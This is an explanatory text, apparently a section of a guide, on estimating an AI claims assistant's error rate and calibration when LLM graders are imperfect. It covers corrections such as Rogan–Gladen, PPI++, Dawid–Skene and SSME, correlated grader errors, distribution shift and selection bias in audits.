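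James Fiedler explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when an evaluator reuses one system's gold sample for another system, PPI++ is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, 1/J is 1.72, which raises the 70% by 16.2 points to 86.2%. The large weight removes the bias but magnifies any error in the grader's estimated sensitivity and specificity.

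Fiedler then tested whether a grader's error rates are the same for different systems. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true answers were known, so Fiedler could check every estimate.

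On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 points. The first grader, Mistral Large, had a sensitivity of 0.99 for Qwen's answers but only 0.75 for Gemma's. It rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct reasoning, so J was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
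|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's gold labels for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with gold labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse. When two models share the same sensitivity and specificity, the correction divides the difference in their raw scores by J, so with J at 0.38, a difference of −12.7 became about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so an evaluator would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model avoided this, but Gemma's J was so small that the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful.

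PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and with Mistral Large as the grader, the interval of +5.9 to +23.7 just missed the true lead. The error probably came from the random draw of gold questions and had little to do with the graders. The gold questions were a third of the test, and Gemma seems to have done unusually well on them. The best weight for Gemma was below 0.1, so its PPI++ estimate was little more than its accuracy on those questions.

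A smaller change could mislead the claims office in the same way. Suppose a new version of the assistant has the same true error rate of 13.8% but writes more persuasively, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the office kept its old gold sample, it would calculate an error rate of 11.4% and report an improvement that had not happened.

Lee and Fiedler disagree about how reasonable it is to assume that the grader's error rates stay the same, though their mathematics does not conflict. Lee and colleagues state that their result depends on this assumption, and they list answer length and style among the things that could change the error rates. They call the assumption mild and realistic because evaluators use the same grader and prompt on both samples, but Fiedler's results show that this is not enough to keep the error rates the same. Fiedler's evidence comes from two small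 models and graders that could not see the final answer, so the errors may be unusually large. But the assumption is also doubtful more generally, because a system's accuracy often falls when the questions are harder, and the grader may make more mistakes on those questions too.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. An interval that excludes zero, as it did in biology, is a strong reason not to share gold labels between models, but one that includes zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval included zero for both graders, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the grader and 5.7 with Gemma 4, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with gold labels for each model gave differences of −0.9 and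 −0.8, with intervals that included the true difference.

The claims office should therefore draw a new random gold sample and use PPI++ whenever the assistant changes. Reusing old labels makes more sense when the assistant is the same and only the proportion of right answers has changed. Even then, a few dozen new gold cases would help show whether the grader still makes the same mistakes. If the grader's error rates depend on the type of question, the office has to measure them for each type.

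### How grading errors distort calibration

The same formula applies at each level of stated confidence, so a faulty grader can make a well-calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose the grader mislabels 5% of answers at random. If 95% of the answers in a group are right, their measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. A system that correctly stated 95% confidence in those answers would seem overconfident by 4.5 percentage points.

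A lenient grader can have the opposite effect:

| True accuracy, equal to stated confidence | Measured with 5% of labels flipped | Measured by the claims grader |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

Random flips pull every measured accuracy towards 50%, which looks like overconfidence at the high confidences that most systems state. The claims grader marks many wrong answers as correct, and wrong answers are more common at low confidence, so a calibrated assistant would look much too cautious at 60%. An auditor who adjusted the system's confidence to fit these labels would make its calibration worse, for example by having it state 90.5% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time.

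If the grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence, the auditor can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each level separately. The assistant examined earlier for calibration stated 99%, 90% or 60% confidence, and the analysis took the grader's marks as true. With this grader's error rates, the result changes:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Marked correct | Corrected accuracy | Confidence minus corrected accuracy |
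|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 94% | 93.1% | +5.9 points |
| 90% | 300 | 90% | 86.2% | +3.8 points |
| 60% | 200 | 80% | 69.0% | −9.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 86.2% | +2.3 points |

Before the correction, the answers at 90% confidence seemed perfectly calibrated, but they are overconfident. The grader's errors caused more than half of the apparent 20-point underconfidence at 60%. Overall, the assistant seemed underconfident by 1.5 points but is slightly overconfident. Expected calibration error falls only from 6.5 points to 5.9, so it barely reflects these changes.

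The assumption of equal error rates is even more doubtful here than between versions of the assistant, because the grader may be more likely to accept a wrong ruling when the assistant states it confidently. If the grader's specificity were 0.40 instead of 0.60 for answers at 99% confidence, their corrected accuracy would be 89.5%, and the assistant would be overconfident by 9.5 points instead of 5.9. A random gold sample of 200 is too small to distinguish these cases, since only about 100 of its answers would be at 99% confidence and only seven to ten of those would be wrong. The adjusters would have to mark many more confident answers to estimate the grader's specificity for them.

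## Estimating accuracy when no label can be trusted

Every correction so far needs at least a small gold sample. Suppose the insurer launches a policy whose wording is so unfamiliar that even the senior adjusters can't reliably say which rulings are right. The office still has 1,000 of the assistant's answers about this policy, and it can ask three different language models to mark each one right or wrong. Under certain assumptions, the office can estimate the three graders' accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers. The most important assumption is that the graders err independently, which is doubtful for language models.

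### Accuracy from agreement

Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, then

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each term on the right is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. With two graders, there is one equation for two unknown accuracies. If they agree on 82% of answers, both could be 90% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 82% accurate. A third grader adds two more equations and only one more unknown. If c₁₂ stands for 2 × agreement − 1 between the first and second graders, and so on for the other pairs, then

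(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose each pair of graders agrees on 820 of the 1,000 answers. Each c is then 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and every grader is 90% accurate. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make every grader 10% accurate, so the office has to assume the graders do better than chance.

The office can now estimate the assistant's error rate. If each grader marks 82% of the answers correct, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true accuracy of (0.82 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 90%, and an error rate of 10%.

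### Graders with unequal errors

Real graders are rarely equally good at recognising right and wrong answers. The office's original grader accepted 98% of right rulings (its sensitivity) but rejected only 60% of wrong ones (its specificity). In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating errors in patient records that gives each grader its own sensitivity and specificity. Three graders can mark an answer in eight ways, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent figures. These are enough to solve for the three sensitivities, the three specificities and the share of answers that are right, if the graders are better than chance and their errors are independent among truly right answers and among truly wrong ones.

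*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation. The auditor starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates as if those guesses were correct. The auditor then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

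The result can differ from a majority vote. If 90% of answers are right and each grader is 90% accurate, the odds that any answer is right start at 9 to 1. Each "correct" mark multiplies the odds by nine, and each "wrong" mark divides them by nine. Two "wrong" marks and one "correct" mark therefore leave even odds, although the answer would be wrong by majority vote.

Dawid and Skene's method is most useful when the annotators differ in quality. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, some expert, some mediocre and two mostly worse than chance, and gave each item three to seven votes. The method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. But the simulation made the annotators' errors independent, as the method assumes.

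Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders are enough if the auditor has two groups of cases with different shares of right answers. In each group, the auditor can observe three figures: how often each grader marks an answer correct, and how often both do. The two groups together give six figures for six unknowns: each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of right answers in each group. If the shares were equal, the second group would give the same three figures as the first.

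The claims office could use routine and difficult questions as its two groups, but Hui and Walter's method also requires each grader to have the same error rates in both. That assumption is as doubtful here as it was for reusing a gold sample.

### When the graders share mistakes

Suppose the three graders all make the same mistake on 10% of the answers and err independently on the rest. Each pair agrees on the shared mistakes, so it needs to agree on only 80% of the other answers to reach 82% agreement overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). By the formula, 80% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.7% on those other answers. The graders are wrong on the shared 10%, so their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 88.7%, or about 80%, but the office would still calculate 90%.

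Counting unanimous marks would not reveal whether the graders share mistakes. With three graders and two possible marks, the pairwise agreement determines the rate of unanimity, which is 73% in either case.

Adding graders may not reveal that they share mistakes. Suppose 10% of the answers are misleading, meaning they look right but are wrong, or the reverse. This might happen because one clause seems to exclude a loss while a definition elsewhere restores the cover. Suppose also that each grader, independently, marks an answer as it appears 90% of the time. However many graders there are, their marks will follow the same pattern as those of graders who are 90% accurate and err independently, but their real accuracy is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

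The office's estimated error rate of 10% would then be the share of answers that seem wrong. The true error rate is 20% if all the misleading answers are wrong but seem correct, and zero if they are all correct but seem wrong.

Similar graders can also make the method overestimate the accuracy of the worse ones. Suppose two of the three graders are the same model under different names and are 80% accurate, while the third errs independently and is 90% accurate. The two copies always agree, and each agrees with the third grader on 74% of the answers. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and only 74% for the third grader, even though it is the most accurate. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models with common training data violate the independence assumption, and that correlated errors can reverse the label an auditor should infer.

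### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

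*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a measure of agreement that subtracts the amount expected from the models' accuracies alone. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more capable models.

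Shared errors can also favour the system under test. If a grader relies on its own knowledge, it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B mark answers without a key. It scored a smaller model from the same family at 71% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although their accuracies on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. Across nine graders, similarity to the grader raised a model's score even after controlling for the model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

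A more recent study tested graders directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. They summarised each panel by an effective number of graders, using the formula for the effective sample size of clustered answers with the average correlation between the graders' errors. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses:

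| Panel | Graders | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The effective number of graders shows how much agreement adds to the evidence from one grader. It does not measure accuracy, since the panel with the fewest effective graders had the most accurate majority vote. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all approve an answer, the office has much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

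Wrong reference labels may account for some of the error correlation among the best graders. When a label is wrong, every grader that chooses the better response is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and the graders independently chose the worse response in 3.5% of pairs. Their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their measured error correlation about 0.55, almost the same as for the three frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation in a panel of small models. But those models erred on more than a third of the pairs, so wrong labels would have had much less effect on their correlation.

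In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each reference label is the majority choice of 100 people, so random labelling mistakes are less of a concern. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%.

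The crowd's majority label may not be correct on such ambiguous items, but the models departed from it in a pattern. About half of the errors on items that all nine models got wrong were mistaken judgments of contradiction. Shared difficulty explained little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent votes. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the reference labels.

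An auditor can test whether graders are dependent before relying on their agreement. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests checking whether the graders' marks remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the true label, and then using a model that includes those correlations. This can find groups of graders that behave alike, but it would not find the misleading answers in the claims office, because the graders' marks there look perfectly independent.

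### Adding a few trusted labels

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation (SSME), a method that combines a few trusted labels with the outputs of several models on many unlabelled cases. SSME works on classification tasks where every model gives a probability for each possible label.

SSME estimates the joint distribution of the models' probabilities within each true class. It takes the class of labelled cases as known, and alternates between estimating the class of the other cases and re-estimating the distributions, much as Dawid and Skene's method does. The auditor then scores each model against the known labels and the estimated probabilities of the unknown ones. Because the distributions are joint, SSME does not require the models' errors to be independent.

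With 20 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, SSME's estimates of the models' accuracies were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five two-class tasks, compared with 3.4 for the closest alternative. SSME was especially helpful for estimating expected calibration error, where it was off by 1.9 points on average. Matching that with labelled cases alone would have taken about 539 labels. The gain was smaller on two text-classification tasks with language models, where using the labels alone gave about 2.3 times as much error as SSME.

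The first version of the paper gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for each task. Three of them show where the method helps:

| Task | Trusted labels | Labels alone | Dawid–Skene | SSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hospital admission | 20 | 7.3 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| | 100 | 3.6 | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 20 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| | 100 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
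| Predicting which molecules inhibit SARS-CoV | 20 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

On the hospital admission task, Dawid and Skene's method did far worse than using 20 labels alone. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that the method assumes classifiers make independent errors, which is unlikely when they are built for the same task, and that it reduces each predicted probability to a yes or no.

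SSME's error on the last two tasks hardly changed as the number of labels increased from 20 to 100, which suggests a bias that the extra labels did not remove. With 100 labels, the ordinary estimate was about as accurate as SSME on one task and slightly more accurate on the other. The method is therefore most useful when trusted labels are very scarce. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If the adjusters could settle only the 20 easiest questions about the new policy, those labels would be a poor guide to the rest.

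### Two worlds with the same evidence

Without any trusted labels, the data cannot show whether a system is calibrated. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in every answer. The same questions, answers, confidences and graders' marks could occur whether it is right 90% of the time, with a calibration error of zero, or 50% of the time, with a calibration error of 40 points.

An auditor who has only these data must report the same calibration error in both worlds. Reporting zero would be 40 points off in the second world. Reporting 20 would be 20 points off in each, and no other number has a smaller worst-case error. More questions or graders would not reduce that error if their results were also the same in both worlds.

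Wang proves more generally that the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the two worlds' calibration errors. Wang puts the largest unavoidable error at 50 points, but this applies only to a system that always states 100% confidence or always states 0%. For an assistant that always states 90%, the worst alternative is that it is never right, which gives an unavoidable error of 45 points.

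Afrin and Shihab consider an auditor who wants to correct a system's stated confidence on a new kind of question, using labelled answers to the old kind and unlabelled answers to the new one. Afrin and Shihab prove that there are two possible worlds where every correction procedure leaves a calibration error of at least 25 points in one or the other. The old labels don't solve this problem, because answers given with 90% confidence may be right less often on the new questions.

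These worst-case results show that unlabelled data cannot guarantee a good estimate, but a particular estimate may still be close to the truth. Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information about calibration" is stronger than the proof supports. If the graders approved most of the assistant's answers and half the answers are wrong, the graders must have accepted many errors. An auditor with good reason to think they wouldn't do that can learn something from their marks.

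Accuracy can still be estimated under assumptions that rule out enough of the possibilities. If the graders do better than chance and err independently, their accuracy can be calculated from how often they agree. Afrin and Shihab show that reweighting the old labels can recover the system's performance on the new questions if the system is right equally often on the same kind of question in both samples. Other assumptions only narrow the estimate to a range. For example, if the office believed that at most 3% of its answers were misleading, its estimated error rate of 10% would become a range of 7% to 13%. The unlabelled marks cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

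### Evidence from outside the marks

Planted errors can test the people who review an answer key, and they can also show whether graders share mistakes. The office could take 100 rulings that a plain clause settles, change one fact in each so that the ruling becomes wrong, and count how many of the errors all the graders miss. Three independent graders, each 90% accurate, would all miss the same planted error about once in 1,000 cases. If all three missed the same ten of the 100, the office would know they share mistakes. But the office can plant only errors it understands, and the most important shared misreadings may be ones no adjuster has noticed.

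How an auditor words the request can also affect the result. In a pilot with a version of ChatGPT, Lavinda presented one sound set of chemistry results and five altered ones. The model found three of the five faults when asked neutrally. It found the other two after Lavinda wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without giving any clue to what it was. In one of those two cases, the model recognised a mistake in the units but kept a conclusion that depended on it. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound results. Six conversations are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why tests with planted errors should also include sound cases and use the office's everyday wording.

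Physical measurement can settle some questions without anyone's opinion. Lavinda's protocol checks an AI system's judgments against melting points, spectra and the conservation of mass. An insurer could send a surveyor to measure a damaged roof, though this would show the size of the loss and not whether the policy covers it.

In mathematics and some software, a formal proof can play a similar role. A small program checks every step against fixed rules, so the auditor does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof. The auditor still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. The claims office cannot prove that its reading of an ambiguous clause is right, but it can recalculate a payout once someone has decided how to read the clause.

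Some answers also get a trustworthy label later, when a claimant appeals against a ruling and a court or ombudsman decides what the policy means. By then, the office may have changed the assistant, so the label applies to an earlier version. Appeals are also a skewed sample, because claimants rarely challenge a ruling that wrongly pays them.

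## Correcting for a sample that does not resemble actual use

The claims office's audit would give the wrong error rate even with a perfect answer key and a perfect grader, because the 1,000 audited answers cover four routine questions for every difficult one, while staff ask both kinds equally often. If the auditor takes the grader's marks as true and knows these proportions, a few lines of arithmetic can correct the mismatch. Other mismatches need other data, and calculation cannot correct some of them, so the auditor first has to find out how the sample differs from actual use.

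### What can change between the audit and use

The *case mix*, the proportions of different kinds of case, can differ between the audit and daily use while the assistant remains equally accurate on each kind. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of routine questions and 30% of difficult ones in daily use, as it was in the audit, the claims office has only this problem.

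The proportion of questions with each correct answer can also change, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose the staff ask whether a loss is covered, and the correct answer was yes for three-quarters of the audited questions but for fewer than half of this month's. If the assistant is more accurate on covered losses than on excluded ones, its error rate will rise.

In a *conditional shift*, the assistant's accuracy changes on cases of the same observed kind. For example, if the insurer revises its policies in July and the assistant keeps applying the old terms, more of its answers will be wrong even though the staff ask the same questions as before.

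| What changes | What must stay the same for a repair | Data the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The error rate on each kind of question | The kind of each audited question, and the mix in the unlabelled log |
| Share of each true answer | How the assistant responds to covered losses, and how it responds to excluded ones | Its error rate on each in the audit, and its answers to the new questions |
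| Accuracy on the same kind of question | No repair from old labels | New labels from actual use |

### Reweighting the audit

To correct the mix of questions, the auditor weights each answer by its question type's share of actual use divided by that type's share of the audit. Answers to routine questions get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and answers to difficult ones get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

| Kind of question | Audited | Marked wrong | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted errors |
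|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 40 | 0.625 | 500 | 25 |
| Difficult | 200 | 60 | 2.5 | 500 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 1,000 | 175 |

The estimated error rate in actual use is therefore 17.5%, not 10%. The interval around the original figure, 8.3% to 12.0%, did not account for this difference.

The same weights correct any average over the cases, including the Brier score. They also change the calibration result. An assistant that always stated 90% confidence was perfectly calibrated over the audited answers, but it is right on only 82.5% of the questions the staff ask, so it is overconfident on those by 7.5 percentage points.

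Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because much of it now depends on 200 difficult questions. For weighted data, the usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is 1,000² / 1,562.5, or 640. That would give a 95% margin of about 2.9 points. The formula assumes, however, that answers of every kind vary equally. The assistant's results on difficult questions vary more than on routine ones, and these are the answers with the large weights. Calculating the variance separately for each kind gives a margin of 3.3 points, or an interval of about 14.2% to 20.8%. If the next audit took 500 questions of each kind, the margin would fall to 2.2 points for the same amount of work.

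The office also has to know the mix of routine and difficult questions in actual use. Sorting logged questions into the two groups takes less work than grading, because the sorter doesn't need to know whether the answers were right. But if the 50% figure came from sorting only 200 logged questions, it could be wrong by about 7 points either way. Each point of error in that figure changes the estimated error rate by a quarter of a point, which raises the total margin from 3.3 points to about 3.7.

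Reweighting would not detect the effect of the revised policies. Suppose they raise the error rate on routine questions from 5% to 15%. The true error rate is then 22.5%, but the reweighted audit still gives 17.5% because the case mix, and therefore the weighting, has not changed. The office can detect the change only by grading some answers given after the revision.

An apparent conditional shift may be a change in the case mix that the categories are too coarse to show. For example, the assistant might be wrong on 20% of questions about overlapping policies and 40% of those about disputed facts. The audit contained equal numbers of each, so the error rate on difficult questions was 30%. If disputed facts make up three-quarters of the difficult questions in daily use, the rate there is 35%. If the auditor records only "routine" and "difficult", the assistant will appear to have become worse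 on difficult questions. Reweighting with three categories (routine, overlapping policies and disputed facts) gives the right overall error rate of 20%.

### Weights for many features

Finer categories make the correction more believable, but there are soon too few audited answers to fill them. Accuracy might depend on the type of policy, the length and language of the question, and the experience of the person asking. Ten features with two values each make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of audited answers.

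Instead of counting each combination, auditors usually train a classifier to tell audited questions from logged ones by their features. The classifier doesn't need to know which answers were right. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, and c is the estimated probability that a question came from the log, its weight is

c / (1 − c)

With only the routine and difficult categories, this gives the same weights as above. A pool of 1,000 audited and 1,000 logged questions contains 200 difficult questions from the audit and 500 from the log, so c is 500/700 and the weight is 2.5.

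The weights can become very unequal. If ten of the 1,000 audited answers resembled a common kind of logged question that the audit had mostly missed, each might get a weight of 50, while the other 990 got about 0.5. The ten answers would then determine about half of the estimate, and the effective sample size would be about 40. Auditors often cap the largest weights to make the estimate less variable, but this brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

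Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is absent from the audit. Suppose a tenth of the staff's questions concern farm policies and the audit contains none. The reweighted error rate then describes only the other nine-tenths, and the office can give only a range for the overall error rate until someone grades some farm questions.

The effective sample size does not detect this failure. The audited answers may need little reweighting relative to one another, in which case the effective sample size stays close to 1,000 and the audit looks like an excellent match. A better check is to look for logged questions that the classifier assigns to the log with near certainty, because these have no counterpart in the audit.

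### When the share of true answers changes

To correct for a change in the proportions of true answers, the office can estimate the new proportions from the assistant's own answers, even though it does not know the true answers to the new questions.

Suppose the audit covers questions with a yes-or-no answer, and the assistant was right about 96% of the covered losses and 80% of the excluded ones. Three-quarters of the losses in the audit were covered, so the error rate was 8%. This month, the assistant says that 50.4% of losses are covered. Treating that figure as the true share is what Igiraneza and colleagues call classifying and counting, and it can greatly overestimate or underestimate the true share. Their example is a model that predicts from a virus's genetic sequence whether the virus resists an antibody treatment. Counting the model's predictions would misstate how common resistance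 has become.

The assistant says "covered" for 96% of covered losses and, by mistake, for 20% of excluded ones. If s is the share truly covered, then

0.504 = 0.96 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

so s is 40%. The expected error rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 20%, or 13.6%, and the office has found it without grading a single new answer. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the assistant in place of the grader.

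*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes this method and a common alternative for models that give a probability for each possible answer. The alternative starts with the audit's shares of true answers. It multiplies each new probability by the ratio of the estimated new share to the old one, rescales the probabilities for each case to add up to one, and averages them across cases to get a better estimate of the shares. It repeats these steps until the shares settle.

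Zhang and colleagues report that earlier comparisons found the repeated method more accurate, but it is guaranteed to reach the true shares only if the model's probabilities are fully calibrated. An auditor still testing whether a system is calibrated cannot assume that. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement. It starts from the model's most confident answers and treats almost all of them as correct. It did better on two standard sets of small images, but it would be riskier for the claims assistant, which was wrong on 6% of the answers it gave at 99% confidence.

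Both repairs also assume that covered losses still look like the covered losses in the audit, and excluded losses like the excluded ones. This is plausible when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, but it is less plausible in insurance. If this month's extra exclusions come from a flood, and the audit contained few flood claims, the assistant may recognise far fewer or far more than 80% of them. The office's estimate would then be precise but based on a false assumption. A few dozen graded flood questions would be enough to reveal a large error.

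### Selection by something nobody recorded

Weights can only use features that someone has recorded. An adjuster might be more likely to save a transcript for the audit when the conversation was long and confusing, or when the answer was surprising. If those answers are also more often wrong, the audit will overstate the error rate, and weighting by the kind of question will not correct it.

The formula that Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccination surveys gives the error that any such selection causes in a sample mean. Meng (2018) derived it in a few steps in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Let R be 1 for an audited answer and 0 for every other answer, and let G be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The audit's error rate is the average of R × G over all the answers, divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true error rate leaves the covariance of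 R and G divided by the fraction audited. Writing the covariance as a correlation ρ times the two standard deviations gives the earlier formula, ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of G. The derivation is algebraic and assumes nothing about how answers entered the audit, but it requires correct marks.

Suppose the assistant has given a million answers, 10% of them wrong, and the office audits 1,000. A correlation of only 0.005 between being audited and being wrong shifts the estimate by

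0.005 × √(999,000/1,000) × 0.3

or about 4.7 percentage points. The audit would report an error rate of 14.7% if wrong answers were more likely to enter it, and 5.3% if they were less likely. Either figure is five standard errors from the truth, so the usual interval would almost certainly miss it. A random sample of about 40 answers would have been as accurate.

Although the correlation is tiny, it represents a considerable skew. For the audit to report 14.7%, wrong answers must be 1.56 times as likely as right ones to enter it. The same correlation can come from a much milder skew when the sample is a larger fraction of the population. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and supporting Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election. In his example, 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) respond, and Trump's supporters are about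 a tenth less likely to respond than everyone else. That skew makes the 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of 400. A skew of a tenth would barely matter to the claims office, whose audit would report 9.1% instead of 10%. It was serious in the election because the race was close and the sample's size implied a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point.

Meng stresses that an auditor cannot estimate the correlation from the sample itself, since every case in it has R equal to 1. The auditor needs outside information about the selection, such as an earlier audit where the true error rate later became known. Without that, the auditor can at least show how much the result depends on the selection. The relative chance of selection, meaning the chance that an error is selected divided by the chance that a correct case is, is easier to think about than a correlation.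 The odds of error in the audit are the true odds multiplied by this relative chance, so dividing by it gives the true odds.

| Chance that a wrong answer enters the audit, compared with a right one | True error rate if the audit reports 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 18.2% |
| The same | 10.0% |
| 1.5 times as high | 6.9% |
| Twice as high | 5.3% |

An office that cannot rule out the first row should not claim that its error rate is below 15%, however many answers it has audited in this way. If it draws the audit at random from the complete log, the selection cannot depend on the answers, so any correlation between the two is due to chance.

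### Why weighting did not repair the vaccine surveys

Weighting by recorded features helps with hidden selection only to the extent that those features account for it. Meng extends the formula to weighted averages and shows that weights can reduce the correlation, as intended, but that unequal weights also increase the factor that multiplies whatever correlation remains. Badly chosen weights can therefore make an estimate worse.

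The two large surveys that overestimated American vaccination in 2021 were both weighted. The Facebook survey was weighted by age, gender and some other characteristics, but not by education or race. After weighting, people without a college degree were still under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. Adding education to the weights would have removed some of the error. But the Census Bureau's survey was weighted by education and race, as well as age, sex and household size, and its estimate was still far too high.

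Bradley and colleagues then reweighted a March wave of the accurate panel of about 1,000 people using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook survey. The panel's error grew by one point, and it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points in the same period. The small panel's advantage must therefore have come mostly from how it recruited people, not from better weights. The company that ran it, for example, provided internet access to members who had none.

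The missing feature may have been political allegiance, which was related both to vaccination and to answering surveys. Neither large survey asked about it. People in rural areas may also have been under-represented. Bradley and colleagues could not fully test either explanation. An auditor would usually be in a worse position, with no official count to show that anything was wrong.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the study, defended the Facebook survey. It accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but argued that no single number can measure a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that the correlation in Meng's formula gives little information about how well a survey tracks trends. The point about the formula is fair, because if an audit overstates the error rate by the same five points every month, the office can still see whether errors are becoming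 more common. For vaccination, however, the bias was not constant. According to the published version of the study, both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The Facebook survey's ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but much better in May (0.78). An office that relies on a skewed audit for trends therefore needs evidence that the skew is stable. Encouraging staff to report more mistakes, for example, would make the assistant appear to get worse.

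### Audits that see only flagged or appealed answers

In many organisations, people check only the answers that an automatic filter flags or that someone complains about. Researchers call the labels from these checks *selective labels*, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label.

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month, and 1,750 of them are wrong. A filter flags 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and senior adjusters check everything it flags.

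| | Wrong | Right | All | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
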